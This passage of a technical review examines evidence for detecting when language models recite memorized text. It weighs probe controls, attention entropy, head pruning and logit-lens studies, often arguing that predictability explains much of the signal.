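These are averages over the layers, and all three models have a positive gap. But in the May version, the null is above chance on the two larger models, at 0.558 and 0.608, so a probe can transfer from some passages to others a little better than guessing even when none of the text is memorized. With a null of 0.608, a perfect probe would have a gap of only about 0.39. The accuracy of 0.907 on Mistral-7B therefore overstates the memorization signal unless we subtract the null.

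The null can also exceed the result for memorized text. Rupa and Andy taught Pythia 70M five invented secrets in a short round of extra training and ran the same procedure on them, which gave an accuracy of 0.44 and a null of 0.70. These secrets don't seem to share whatever the licences have in common inside the model.

### Legal language and invented codes

Four of the seven passages are software licences. A probe tested on one of them has trained on the other three, so leaving out a passage does not leave out its genre. Rupa and Andy tested the effect of genre separately by giving 19 passages of legal language that GPT-2 Medium had not memorized to the probes for that model. The probe at the embedding layer, before any attention or feed-forward block has run, labelled 93.9% of them as memorized, while the layer-21 probe labelled 14.9% as memorized.

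This is good evidence that genre doesn't fully explain the probe's results at layer 21. At the embedding layer, the probe can only detect vocabulary, and it fails as expected. But the 19 passages were presumably also harder for the model to predict than the licences it had memorized, so a probe that detects the model's confidence would pass this test too.

Rupa and Andy's vocabulary control is less convincing. They trained a toy model on a secret with arbitrary characters, "The launch code for Project XKQVZ is 73916", and compared it with the same sentence ending in 29481. The probe separated the two perfectly, which they interpret as ruling out token identity. But the two numbers are different strings, and, as they explain, a probe trained on one pair of texts always reaches 1.000. A probe that detected only the digits would give the same result.

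### A network that has never been trained

A randomly initialised network has the same layers as the trained model, but its weights are still the random values set before training. It has not learned English or memorized any text, such as the Apache licence, but its layers still pass along information about the input tokens in scrambled form. Any gap it shows must therefore come from differences between the texts, not from memorization.

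On Pythia 70M, the mean gap was +0.188 with random weights and +0.323 after training. The untrained network reproduces about 58% of the trained network's gap, and the remaining +0.135 requires training. The null comparison evidently left some of the wording differences it was meant to remove.

With random weights, the gap peaked at +0.33 in layer 1 and fell to −0.04 in layer 6, the last. In a separate experiment, Rupa and Andy measured gaps of +0.324 in layer 1 and +0.372 in layer 6 of the trained model. So training seems to add nothing in layer 1 and about 0.41 in layer 6. They conclude that the signature in the deep layers is real and comes from training, which is reasonable for this model. A detector should therefore avoid the first layers, where mentioning a source such as the Bible also easily misled Slonski's probe.

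Even if the deep-layer gap comes from training, it may not come from memorization. Besides particular passages, a trained network has learned grammar, legal phrasing and how to predict ordinary text, and any of these could produce a gap that a random network lacks. The fairest comparison would be with a model trained on the same data minus the passages in question.

The May version also has no random-weight control for GPT-2 Medium or Mistral-7B, which Rupa and Andy list as future work. The untrained gap may be quite different in another architecture, so we can't subtract Pythia's +0.188 from GPT-2 Medium's +0.191. But if GPT-2 Medium's untrained gap were as large as Pythia's, almost none of its +0.191 would be left, so the missing control could change how we interpret that result.

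### When accuracy falls below chance

A probe that gets every answer wrong is as informative as one that gets every answer right, because reversing its answers makes them all correct. For example, the memorized version may have the higher value along some direction in six passages and the lower value in a seventh. A probe trained on the first six will then be consistently wrong when tested on the seventh, even though the two versions are perfectly separated.

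Orientation-corrected accuracy takes this into account:

$$a_{\text{corrected}} = \max(a,\ 1-a)$$

Rupa and Andy's method for erasing memorized text from a model's hidden states lowers a probe's accuracy on Pythia 70M to 0.07. Reversing the probe's predictions would raise its accuracy to 0.93, so the information is still there, and a score that low doesn't show that the text was erased.

A below-chance null also inflates the gap. On Pythia 70M the null averaged 0.449, and subtracting it gives a gap of 0.323, while subtracting 0.5 would give 0.272. The current version reports a peak gap of +0.643. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the null at that layer must be 0.357 or lower. Reversing the null probe's predictions would raise its accuracy to at least 0.643 and reduce the gap to at most 0.357. Much of that peak therefore comes from a null probe that was reliably wrong, rather than from a better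 result on memorized text.

The corrected accuracy shows whether a layer contains any information that separates the texts. For a working detector, the raw accuracy is more appropriate, because nobody knows in advance whether the answer for a new passage should be reversed. The correction also raises the score of random guessing. On 24 independent coin tosses, the larger of the shares of heads and tails averages 0.58. So the corrected accuracy should be compared with a null corrected in the same way, not with 0.5.

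### Seven passages are a small sample

Seven passages and 24 prefixes give 168 hidden states of memorized text at each layer. These states are not independent, because each passage appears 24 times with only the opening changed. For a claim about memorized text in general, the sample size is therefore seven passages, or five for Mistral-7B.

In samples this small, chance can produce high scores. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for brain-imaging research, cites simulations in which classifiers reached up to 70% accuracy on two classes whose labels were meaningless. It recommends using a statistical test that accounts for sample size instead of comparing accuracy with 50%. For Mistral-7B, Rupa and Andy report that four of the five passages contribute positively. If a coin toss decided the direction of each passage's contribution,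 at least four of the five would contribute positively 19% of the time.

Most of the robustness checks don't address this problem. Retraining the probe with five random seeds gave the same result to about three decimal places, which is expected because a linear probe of this type has a single best solution. Resampling the 24 prefixes gave a narrow 95% interval for GPT-2 Medium, from +0.184 to +0.196, but that interval describes uncertainty about other prefixes, not other passages. Dropping one passage at a time is more informative. The gap stayed positive in all seven runs, but it ranged from +0.095 to +0.250, and dropping the BSD licence halved it.

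Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that their probe's stability does not show that it would work in another domain. Its direction hardly changed when they trained it on different subsets of the data (the average cosine similarity was 0.999, where 1 means identical), and it separated memorized from other sequences with an AUC of up to 0.93 in a small Llama model.

The current version of Rupa and Andy's paper answers part of the objection with 30 passages that they confirmed were in the training data by searching the corpus. The gap peaks at +0.413 in the best layer. The average is lower, but a peak this large on four times as many passages makes it unlikely that the earlier results were due to a few unusual licences.

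The lookup also matters because Rupa and Andy selected the other pools by likelihood, which measures the model's output. For Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Medium, a passage qualified if its average log-probability per token was above −2 (a probability of about 14%), which is far too low to indicate recitation. The four licences ranged from −1.58 to −0.47 on Pythia 70M (about 21% to 63% per token), so the model would probably fail to recite 32 tokens of some of them. More importantly, selecting by likelihood fills the memorized class with text that the model predicts well. A probe trained on it may have learned to detect confidence, like the residual-stream entry that topped Slonski's ranking. Corpus lookup establishes that the model saw the text, but it doesn't show that the model can recite it or ensure that the controls are equally predictable.

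The written controls have a related weakness. The null compares one paraphrase with another, so it doesn't control for general differences between paraphrases and originals. Lawyers drafted the licences, and somebody else reworded them much later for an experiment. If rewording leaves a consistent trace, the probe can use it on every passage, and its whole effect on the gap will look like memorization. A better null would pair originals that the model has not memorized with their own paraphrases, and the May version comes closer to this by using unmemorized passages.

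Any comparison of this kind, including Cooper and colleagues' comparison of members and non-members, depends on how well the two groups match. In membership benchmarks, the groups are often poorly matched because the non-members are newer, so a classifier can tell them apart by date.

Researchers can avoid writing control texts if they decide what goes into the training data. *Hubble* (2025) introduced models trained with deliberately inserted texts, including one sentence from each of several paraphrase pairs in which both sentences existed before training. The models began to assign a higher probability to the inserted sentence after as few as four copies. *Hubble* measured output probabilities here, but the same pairs could be used to test hidden states. If a probe picked out the inserted sentence in pairs it had not seen, and failed on a model trained without the insertions, its success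 would be much harder to explain by wording.

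## Does attention become more concentrated when a model recites?

Attention seems to be slightly more concentrated when the text is memorized, but the difference may only reflect how predictable that text is. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports the most direct measurements, which compare memorized and non-memorized passages in two models. No published study appears to have tested how well attention entropy, the usual measure of concentration, detects recitation in a language model.

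### Measuring concentration

The attention weights of one head for one token sum to one, so we can treat them as a probability distribution and compute its entropy. The token at position $i$ can draw on itself and the $i-1$ tokens before it, which gives

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}$$

Suppose a head gives four tokens weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large weight contributes 0.04 bits and each small one 0.07, so the entropy $H$ is about 0.24 bits. An even spread of 0.25 each gives 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. The quantity $2^{H}$ is easier to picture because it is the number of tokens in an even spread with the same entropy. It is 1.2 for the concentrated head and 4 for the even one.

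The maximum grows with the length of the context, from 5 bits at the 32nd token to 6 bits at the 64th. A head that always spread its attention evenly would therefore seem to lose concentration as the text went on. Dividing by the maximum corrects this:

$$\hat{H}_i = \frac{H_i}{\log_2 i}$$

The two heads in the example then score 0.12 and 1. The first token has no normalised score, because it can attend only to itself.

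The correction doesn't work for every head. A head that always splits its attention evenly between the two previous tokens has an entropy of 1 bit at every position, so its normalised score falls from 0.20 at the 32nd token to 0.17 at the 64th, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Comparing recited and novel text at the same positions is safer.

Pythia 12B has 1,440 attention heads, so a 64-token passage produces about 92,000 entropies, one per head per token. Averaging them all could easily hide a few heads that respond strongly to memorized text.

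### Other reasons for low entropy

Entropy depends on how unequal the weights are, not on which tokens receive them. The head in the example has an entropy of 0.24 bits whichever token receives the 0.97 weight. In many language models, some heads put nearly all their attention on the first token of the text when no other token is useful. The head is probably idle if the 0.97 falls on that first token, but it may be helping the model recall what comes next if the weight falls on a distinctive word in a licence.

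Copying from the prompt also concentrates attention. Slonski found that many heads in the early layers attend only to earlier copies of the current token. Other heads attend mostly to the repeated token or to the token the model is about to predict. Attention entropy could therefore be low when a user pastes in a paragraph and asks for it back, even if the model recalls nothing from its weights.

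Line breaks attract attention too. They appear as vertical bars in the attention tables that Dentan and colleagues examined, because many later tokens attend to the same break. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the breaks help the model locate a token's position in the text. Code, licences and song lyrics contain many line breaks and are often memorized, so a detector based on entropy could be detecting layout instead of recitation.

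One possible remedy is to ignore the first token and the line breaks, then rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. But if the 0.97 in the example is on the first token, the other three weights become one third each, and the entropy rises from 0.24 bits to 1.58, the maximum for three tokens. The new value describes only 3% of the head's attention, so a detector would also need a measure of how much attention was discarded.

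### Entropy on memorized text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro studied GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and a version of Pythia (2.8 billion). They compared memorized (extractable) passages with an equal number of passages from the same training data that the model failed to reproduce exactly.

Besides entropy, they counted saturated rows, in which one token receives more than 95% of a head's attention. They also measured the gap between the model's two highest next-token scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

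| Average | Pythia 2.8B, memorized | Pythia 2.8B, non-memorized | GPT-2 XL, memorized | GPT-2 XL, non-memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy per head | 2.08 | 2.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Saturated rows per head | 22,400 | 15,990 | 33,845 | 19,185 |
| Gap between top two scores | 8.79 | 2.01 | 7.68 | 2.02 |

Attention entropy was 6% lower on memorized text in Pythia and less than 2% lower in GPT-2 XL. If the values use natural logarithms, as is common, the typical Pythia head spread its attention over the equivalent of about eight tokens on memorized text, rather than nine. These are averages over thousands of passages. We can't compute an AUC without knowing how much entropy varies within each group, and with a gap this small the groups may overlap heavily.

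Saturated attention rows look more promising. Memorized text produced 40% more of them in Pythia and 76% more in GPT-2 XL. Different heads also focused on the same token more often. Recitation may therefore involve occasional sharp peaks in attention that barely affect the average entropy, and if so, a detector should count those peaks.

The last row of the table is the main reason for doubt. A gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up, while a gap of 2.01 makes it about seven times as probable. The two groups therefore differ in predictability as well as in memorization. Text that is predictable but not memorized, such as a list of consecutive numbers, might produce just as many sharp peaks. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that they did not match the groups for predictability and that their evidence is correlational.

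Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, measured concentration in a test of membership rather than recitation. They calculated how far each row of attention weights is from an even spread over all $T$ tokens of the text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(A_i \,\|\, U_T) = \log T - H_i$$

This measure subtracts the entropy from its maximum possible value, so a higher value means more concentrated attention. In the four-token example, it is $2 - 0.24 = 1.76$ bits. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, texts from the training data had higher values than other texts in every layer. The early layers spread attention almost evenly across the tokens of both groups of texts. The difference between the groups was clearer in the deeper layers, although Zaree and colleagues describe it as relatively small in some layers.

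The test used WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages with the usual problem that the non-members are newer than the members. Results from the full AttenMIA classifier add to this concern. The classifier uses changes in attention between layers, or in response to altered text, rather than this measure of concentration. With the between-layer features, it reached an AUC of 0.99 on 32-token WikiMIA passages with Pythia 6.9B. The same features reached only 0.61 on Wikipedia text from MIMIR, a benchmark that takes both members and non-members from the Pile.

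### A head that attends to rare words

How concentrated attention is may matter less than which tokens receive it. Stoehr and colleagues computed gradients for memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M, and these pointed to the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1. That matrix determines what information the head passes on rather than which tokens it attends to.

Stoehr and colleagues then examined which tokens the head attends to. They took the attention from the first generated token to the 50 prompt tokens, ranked those tokens by their frequency in the corpus, and added up the attention at each rank. Head 2 attended more to rarer tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and frequency. In one paragraph, it attended more to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words such as "of".

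Changing one of these rare words can severely disrupt the recitation. When Stoehr and colleagues replaced "email" with a random token, the model got 45 fewer tokens right before its first error, out of a possible 50, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. They suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. On average, though, changing one prompt token disrupted memorized paragraphs less than others.

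The finding doesn't give us a way to detect recitation from how concentrated the head's attention is. Stoehr and colleagues calculated the correlation over all the paragraphs in their corpus, most of which the model had not memorized. The head evidently attends more to rare words whether or not the model goes on to recite. The entropy of its attention would also depend on the prompt's vocabulary. A prompt with one rare word could bring the entropy close to zero, while one with five words that receive equal attention would give 2.3 bits, even if the model recited both paragraphs perfectly.

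### Switching attention off

Another way to test the role of attention is to disable some of it and see whether the model can still recite. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal did this in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025), using two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models and about 15,000 memorized samples for each family. In one attention block at a time, they replaced every matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix. Each token then attends only to itself, so the block can't bring in information from earlier in the text. They didn't use the simpler method of setting the block's output to zero because it tends to make the model produce gibberish.

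The effect of disabling a block depended on its depth. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B, disabling one block greatly reduced recitation with little loss on standard benchmarks. Disabling an early block also stopped recitation, but only because the model could no longer write coherent text. Disabling a single block had less effect on larger models. When Menta and colleagues disabled a whole quarter of the blocks at once, exact recitation fell almost to zero in all six models, and benchmark scores fell least when they disabled the last quarter.

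They also derived a limit on how much the replacement can change a block's output for the last token:

$$\|v_{\text{identity}} - v\| \le (1 + \|W\|)\,M\,(1-\alpha) + \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight that the token normally gives itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and any other token's, $W$ is a linear approximation of the feed-forward block, and $\epsilon$ covers the error of that approximation. If the token already attends mostly to itself, $1-\alpha$ is small, so little changes. A change in an early layer can also grow as it passes through later ones, which fits the collapse that Menta and colleagues observed. But these are upper limits, so they can't prove that the actual change is larger in early layers.

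The experiment has an awkward implication for entropy as a signal. A row with a single weight of 1 has an entropy of exactly zero. Menta and colleagues made attention as concentrated as it can possibly be, and recitation fell. So concentration alone doesn't produce recitation, and a detector that looked only at entropy would have read these blocks as a strong sign of it. (Menta and colleagues do report low "completion entropy" on memorized text, but this describes the next-token probabilities, not attention.)

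Stoehr and colleagues found an important head near the bottom of the network, while Menta and colleagues found that the upper layers matter. Dentan and colleagues, who trained classifiers on whole attention maps, attribute the difference to the kinds of text used. They found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' samples were code, whose regular syntax the model can often continue using simple connections in the lower layers. Less predictable memorized text depended more on attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers.

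### Removing heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed individual heads instead of whole blocks. They gave each head an on-off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without worsening the model's predictions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not use memorized passages to choose the heads. They counted how many memorized sequences the model still reproduced from a 32-token prefix, and compared this with the count after removing the same number of heads at random. Perplexity, in the last column, is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

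| Model | Heads removed | Reproduced before | Reproduced after, chosen heads | Reproduced after, random heads | Perplexity: before / chosen / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 |

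Removing random heads also stopped most of the recitation, but it badly damaged the model. Removing the chosen heads did not cause such damage, at least on WikiText, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the recitations lost when they were removed. The random-removal result for GPT-2 XL needs checking because a second experiment, which removed only 558 heads, has identical counts at all three prefix lengths, which looks like a copying error.

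Exact-match counts can also exaggerate the effect. If each token independently had a 94% chance of staying unchanged after the removal, only 14% of 32-token continuations would be unchanged, about the same share as in Pythia 2.8B. The pruned model might still produce most of a passage with a word or two changed. Menta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also counting matching tokens, which fell sharply too.

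After the removal, the average entropy per head on memorized text rose from 2.08 to 3.65 in Pythia 2.8B. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that losing the most concentrated heads can't have caused this, because their method did not select heads by entropy. But the method could still have removed many idle heads, which attend only to the first token and are therefore both highly concentrated and easy to do without. Removing concentrated heads can't explain the whole increase, because even if every removed head had an entropy of zero, the remaining 628 would have averaged only 3.39 beforehand. Some of the remaining heads must therefore have become more diffuse.

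In the pruned GPT-2 XL, entropy was 0.10 higher on memorized text than on other text, yet memorized text produced 32% more saturated rows per head. Average entropy can be higher even when more rows are saturated. For example, ten rows of 3 bits each average 3 bits and include no saturated row, while nine rows of 4 bits and one of zero average 3.6 bits and include one. Whether attention counts as more concentrated therefore depends on the measure.

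Heads chosen for one model may not work for another either. The heads that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro could remove differed from model to model. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) studied 20 open models from six families and tested heads by replacing a head's output with the average output of the others in its layer. A small set of heads was important for most kinds of memorized text, but their distribution across the layers differed between families. A detector that uses particular heads in Pythia would probably need its heads chosen again for OLMo.

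These results show that recitation uses attention, but they don't show that the attention heads store the passages. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* found that models can memorize new text while their attention heads stay frozen.

### Entropy as a detector in image models

Attention entropy has worked well as a detector in text-to-image models, but in the opposite direction for much of the process. These models turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, cross-attention lets the parts of the picture draw on the tokens of the user's prompt. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) tested prompts known to make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images and 500 ordinary prompts written by ChatGPT.

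With ordinary prompts, entropy falls as attention gradually settles on a marker that the system places before the prompt, which carries none of the prompt's meaning. With memorized prompts, more attention stays on particular words or on the tokens after the prompt, so entropy is higher in the late steps. Ren and colleagues combined the entropy over the last fifth of the steps with a measure of how attention to the tokens after the prompt changes, and got an AUC of 0.9998 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.978 for version 2.0. Using a single layer at the first step also gave an AUC of at least 0.993 in both versions, which would allow detection before the picture exists.

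The result depends partly on which non-memorized prompts are used for comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) retested the same entropy scores and attributed a difference in the results to this choice. The type of memorization also matters. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), exact copies involve unusually high attention to the marker that ends the prompt, but copies of a template don't.

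Ren and colleagues also calculate entropy differently. They average the weights over heads, layers and parts of the picture before computing it, whereas Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compute it for each head first. If one head puts all its attention on "dogs" and another puts all of it on "grass", each has an entropy of zero, but their averaged weights have an entropy of 1 bit. Ren and colleagues' measure can therefore rise because heads attend to different words, even if each head attends to only one.

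There is no particular reason to expect the attention pattern from Stable Diffusion to reappear in a language model. Stable Diffusion attends to the same prompt at every step as it refines an image, while a language model's context grows to include each token it writes. A head that contributes little may also concentrate its attention on the first token, whether the model is reciting or writing ordinary text. A fair test would measure each head separately, compare recited passages with equally predictable novel text at the same positions, and score the result on passages that weren't used to choose the heads.

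## Does the next word emerge at different layers when text is memorized?

The next word gains most of its probability in the later layers whether or not the text is memorized. Memorized words end up with much higher probabilities, and the gap often appears before the last layer. But most of the difference seems to be the model's higher confidence, which a detector can measure from the final probabilities alone.

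### Stopping the model halfway

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the hidden state $h_l$ after an earlier layer $l$. We rescale the hidden state with the model's final normalization, multiply it by the output matrix $W_U$, and turn the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The logit lens leaves out everything that the later layers would add. After "free of", for example, it gives the probability that "charge" would have if the model stopped at layer $l$. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may also rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

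The bigger problem is that early layers can represent the same information in a different form from the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In two other models, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The logit lens also favors some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

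Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates each hidden state into the form that the last layer uses:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ for each layer to bring $p_l$ as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family tested.

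The tuned lens and the logit lens can give opposite results for the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B and found that one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time after layer 1, compared with 33% after the last layer. About 80% of these early top predictions changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers. The main studies of memorized text used the logit lens, so their early-layer results call for some caution.

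For each layer, we can record the rank and probability of the token that the model finally predicts. We can also record the first layer where this token ranks first, although it may lose the lead again. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) therefore uses the settling layer, from which the top prediction matches the final one and no longer changes. Here is an invented example for a model with 24 layers:

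| After layer | "charge" in the licence: rank | "charge": probability | "harbor" in a new sentence: rank | "harbor": probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,000 | 0.00 | 2,000 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 300 | 0.00 | 150 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.22 |

In the layers shown, "charge" and "harbor" both first reach the top rank at layer 16, but "charge" keeps it from then on, while "harbor" holds it consistently only from layer 24. A detector could use that difference, or the 0.58 gap between the two words' probabilities at layer 20. But the gap is even larger at the last layer, where no lens is needed.

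### Spilt milk

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, were the first to describe a layer pattern specific to memorized text. They wanted phrases that a model could complete only from memory. Each phrase had to have a single correct last word in any context, and predicting that word had to require the whole prompt. After "crying over spilt", a model that has memorized the idiom will predict "milk", while one that hasn't might predict any liquid. "It's raining cats and" is unsuitable because "cats" alone suggests "dogs".

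They removed idioms of fewer than four words, those whose ending most of four test models could guess from a fragment, and those whose last word was too close in meaning to another word in the phrase. This left 814 idioms. They counted an idiom as memorized if a model predicted its last word correctly. GPT-2 Medium got 364 right and GPT-2 Large got 392. Two versions of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in a hidden word, got 230 and 305.

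The comparison groups were short fragments from Wikipedia and the idioms each model got wrong. In every group, Haviv and colleagues tracked the word the model eventually predicted, so for a failed idiom they tracked the wrong guess.

Memorized idioms went through two phases. In the first, candidate promotion, the next word rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top while its probability stayed close to zero. In the second, confidence boosting, its probability rose steeply. In GPT-2 Large, the first phase lasted until about layer 20 of 36, with the probability still below 0.1, so the "early layers" in this account can be more than half the network. The final probability for memorized idioms averaged above 0.6 in all four models. The comparison groups reached about 0.2, and their phases were less distinct.

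The first phase varies a lot between idioms, which the averages hide. Haviv and colleagues sorted GPT-2 Medium's memorized idioms into seven clusters, and in the cluster with 55% of the idioms, the next word already ranked well at the start. The average starting rank of about 6,000 must therefore come mostly from the other clusters. All seven clusters showed the late growth in confidence. Recall evidently does not require a long climb through the ranks, at least as the logit lens measures it.

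They then tested the phases by intervention, on 100 memorized idioms in GPT-2 Medium. Each feed-forward block in this model outputs the sum of contributions from 4,096 neurons. They removed either the ten largest contributions or all the rest, in up to three neighboring layers at a time. In the first ten layers, removing the rest often changed the predicted word, and in the first layer it did so for all 100 idioms. In the upper layers, removing the rest rarely changed the predicted word and mainly lowered its probability.

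This shows that the model needs its early layers to complete an idiom, but it may need them just as much for any other text. Haviv and colleagues ran the intervention only on memorized idioms. In Menta and colleagues' experiments, disabling an early attention block made the models incoherent in general, so a similar test on ordinary sentences would be an important control.

### A late jump in twenty models

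The second phase is not specific to memorized text. Chen and colleagues also applied the logit lens to their 20 models, comparing passages where the model reproduced all 32 tokens of the continuation with passages where it got none right. In both groups, the probability rose slowly through the early layers and then jumped in the later ones. They concluded that the jump is mainly a general part of producing output.

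*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports the same pattern in a task unrelated to recitation, where the prompt tells a model not to use a certain word. With or without this instruction, the word's probability stays near zero until layer 21 of 28 and then rises sharply, though it falls again when the model obeys.

Some of the jump comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. The probability of a token is $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ is the logarithm of the odds in the token's favor. If $z$ grows at a constant rate through the network, from −6 to 4 in steps of 2, the probability goes 0.002, 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98. The probability rises sharply in the middle even though the evidence for the token grows steadily. If $z$ stops at −1.4 instead, the probability ends at 0.2 without much of a jump.

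In Haviv and colleagues' results, $p$ ended above 0.6 for memorized idioms and near 0.2 for the comparison texts. Given those final values, we would expect a steeper second phase for the idioms, whatever the reason for the difference. Plotting $z$ instead of $p$ would show whether memorized words also gain support at a different rate.

Chen and colleagues found that memorized tokens led unmemorized ones in the later layers, often by more than 0.5, well before the last layer. But they don't specify which token they tracked in unmemorized text. If it was the true next token, a large lead is almost guaranteed, because the unmemorized passages are ones where the model got every token wrong. If it was the model's own prediction, the lead means that the model was more confident when it recited. That would match Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's finding of a much larger gap between the top two scores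 on memorized text. Either way, the lead doesn't separate memorization from predictability.

They also added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer, at 10% to 50% of the stream's typical magnitude, and compared the attention heads with those of the undisturbed model. The heads differed most in the early layers and became more similar in later layers, so the models partly corrected the disturbance. This correction was weaker for memorized passages, and recitation became less accurate as the noise increased.

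Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare the recall and later layers turn it into probabilities. The noise experiment is compatible with this idea but can't establish it. Noise added at the first layer passes through every later one, so the damage could occur at any layer. Adding the same amount of noise at a later layer, such as layer 20, would show whether early layers are really more sensitive.

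### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies agree that the next word's probability rises in the late layers, that it ends higher for memorized text, and that early layers probably do much of the retrieval. But Haviv and colleagues treat the two phases as characteristic of recall, whereas Chen and colleagues consider the late jump common to all text. They disagree partly because Chen and colleagues tracked only probability, which barely changes during candidate promotion, so their curves can't show whether that phase is specific to memorized text.

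Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because Haviv and colleagues found their pattern in two quite different architectures and Chen and colleagues found theirs in all six model families.

The length of the text probably matters more. An idiom test covers one word after a prompt of a few words, while Chen and colleagues' passages continue for 32 tokens. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on correct answers of three tokens, such as "New York City". In Pythia 6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12, because later tokens are easier to predict once the model has produced the earlier ones. An average over a whole passage therefore mixes tokens that emerge at very different layers.

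The layer also depends on the kind of word. In the same model, articles and other determiners first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. Idioms often end in a noun, such as "milk" or "molehill", but a licence contains many words like "the" and "of". A detector that treated early emergence as a sign of memorization could flag "the" in an entirely new sentence.

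Predictability could explain more than either of these. Belrose and colleagues measured prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing, for Pythia 12B on multiple-choice questions. They compared it with how early in training the model settled on its answer to each question. Questions that took longer to learn also tended to take more layers to answer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 across eleven tasks. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two tasks.

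So a next-word prediction that settles at an early layer largely indicates that the text is easy for the model, memorized or not. Neither Haviv and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared recited and novel tokens with the same final probability, part of speech and position in the text. That comparison would show what memorization adds.

### When the memorized answer comes last

Memorized output can also emerge later than other output. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small four-layer model to add four-digit numbers and gave it wrong answers for 5% of the training problems. The model learned to add and also memorized the wrong answers almost perfectly.

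They applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer on those corrupted problems. Just before the last layer, the top prediction was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. After the last layer, it was the memorized digit nearly every time. The model had apparently computed the correct sum and then replaced it. The order was similar in a second task, which asked about relationships between invented people. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that classifiers distinguished a planted code from a correct total more accurately in deeper layers.

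This is probably because the memorized answer contradicts what the model would otherwise predict, so something has to override the normal computation. "Charge" after "free of" contradicts nothing, so it can become the top prediction at an early layer. In a real passage, we might expect a late switch only at an unusual word or a typing error that the model has memorized. No single layer would then indicate recitation, and a detector would have to examine how the prediction for each token changes across all layers.

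### How much of the signal is confidence?

Haviv and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish idioms the model had memorized from idioms it failed to complete, based on how the predicted word emerged across the layers. They tested it on equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
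|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| The tokens themselves | 58.0% | 59.4% | 58.8% | 71.6% |

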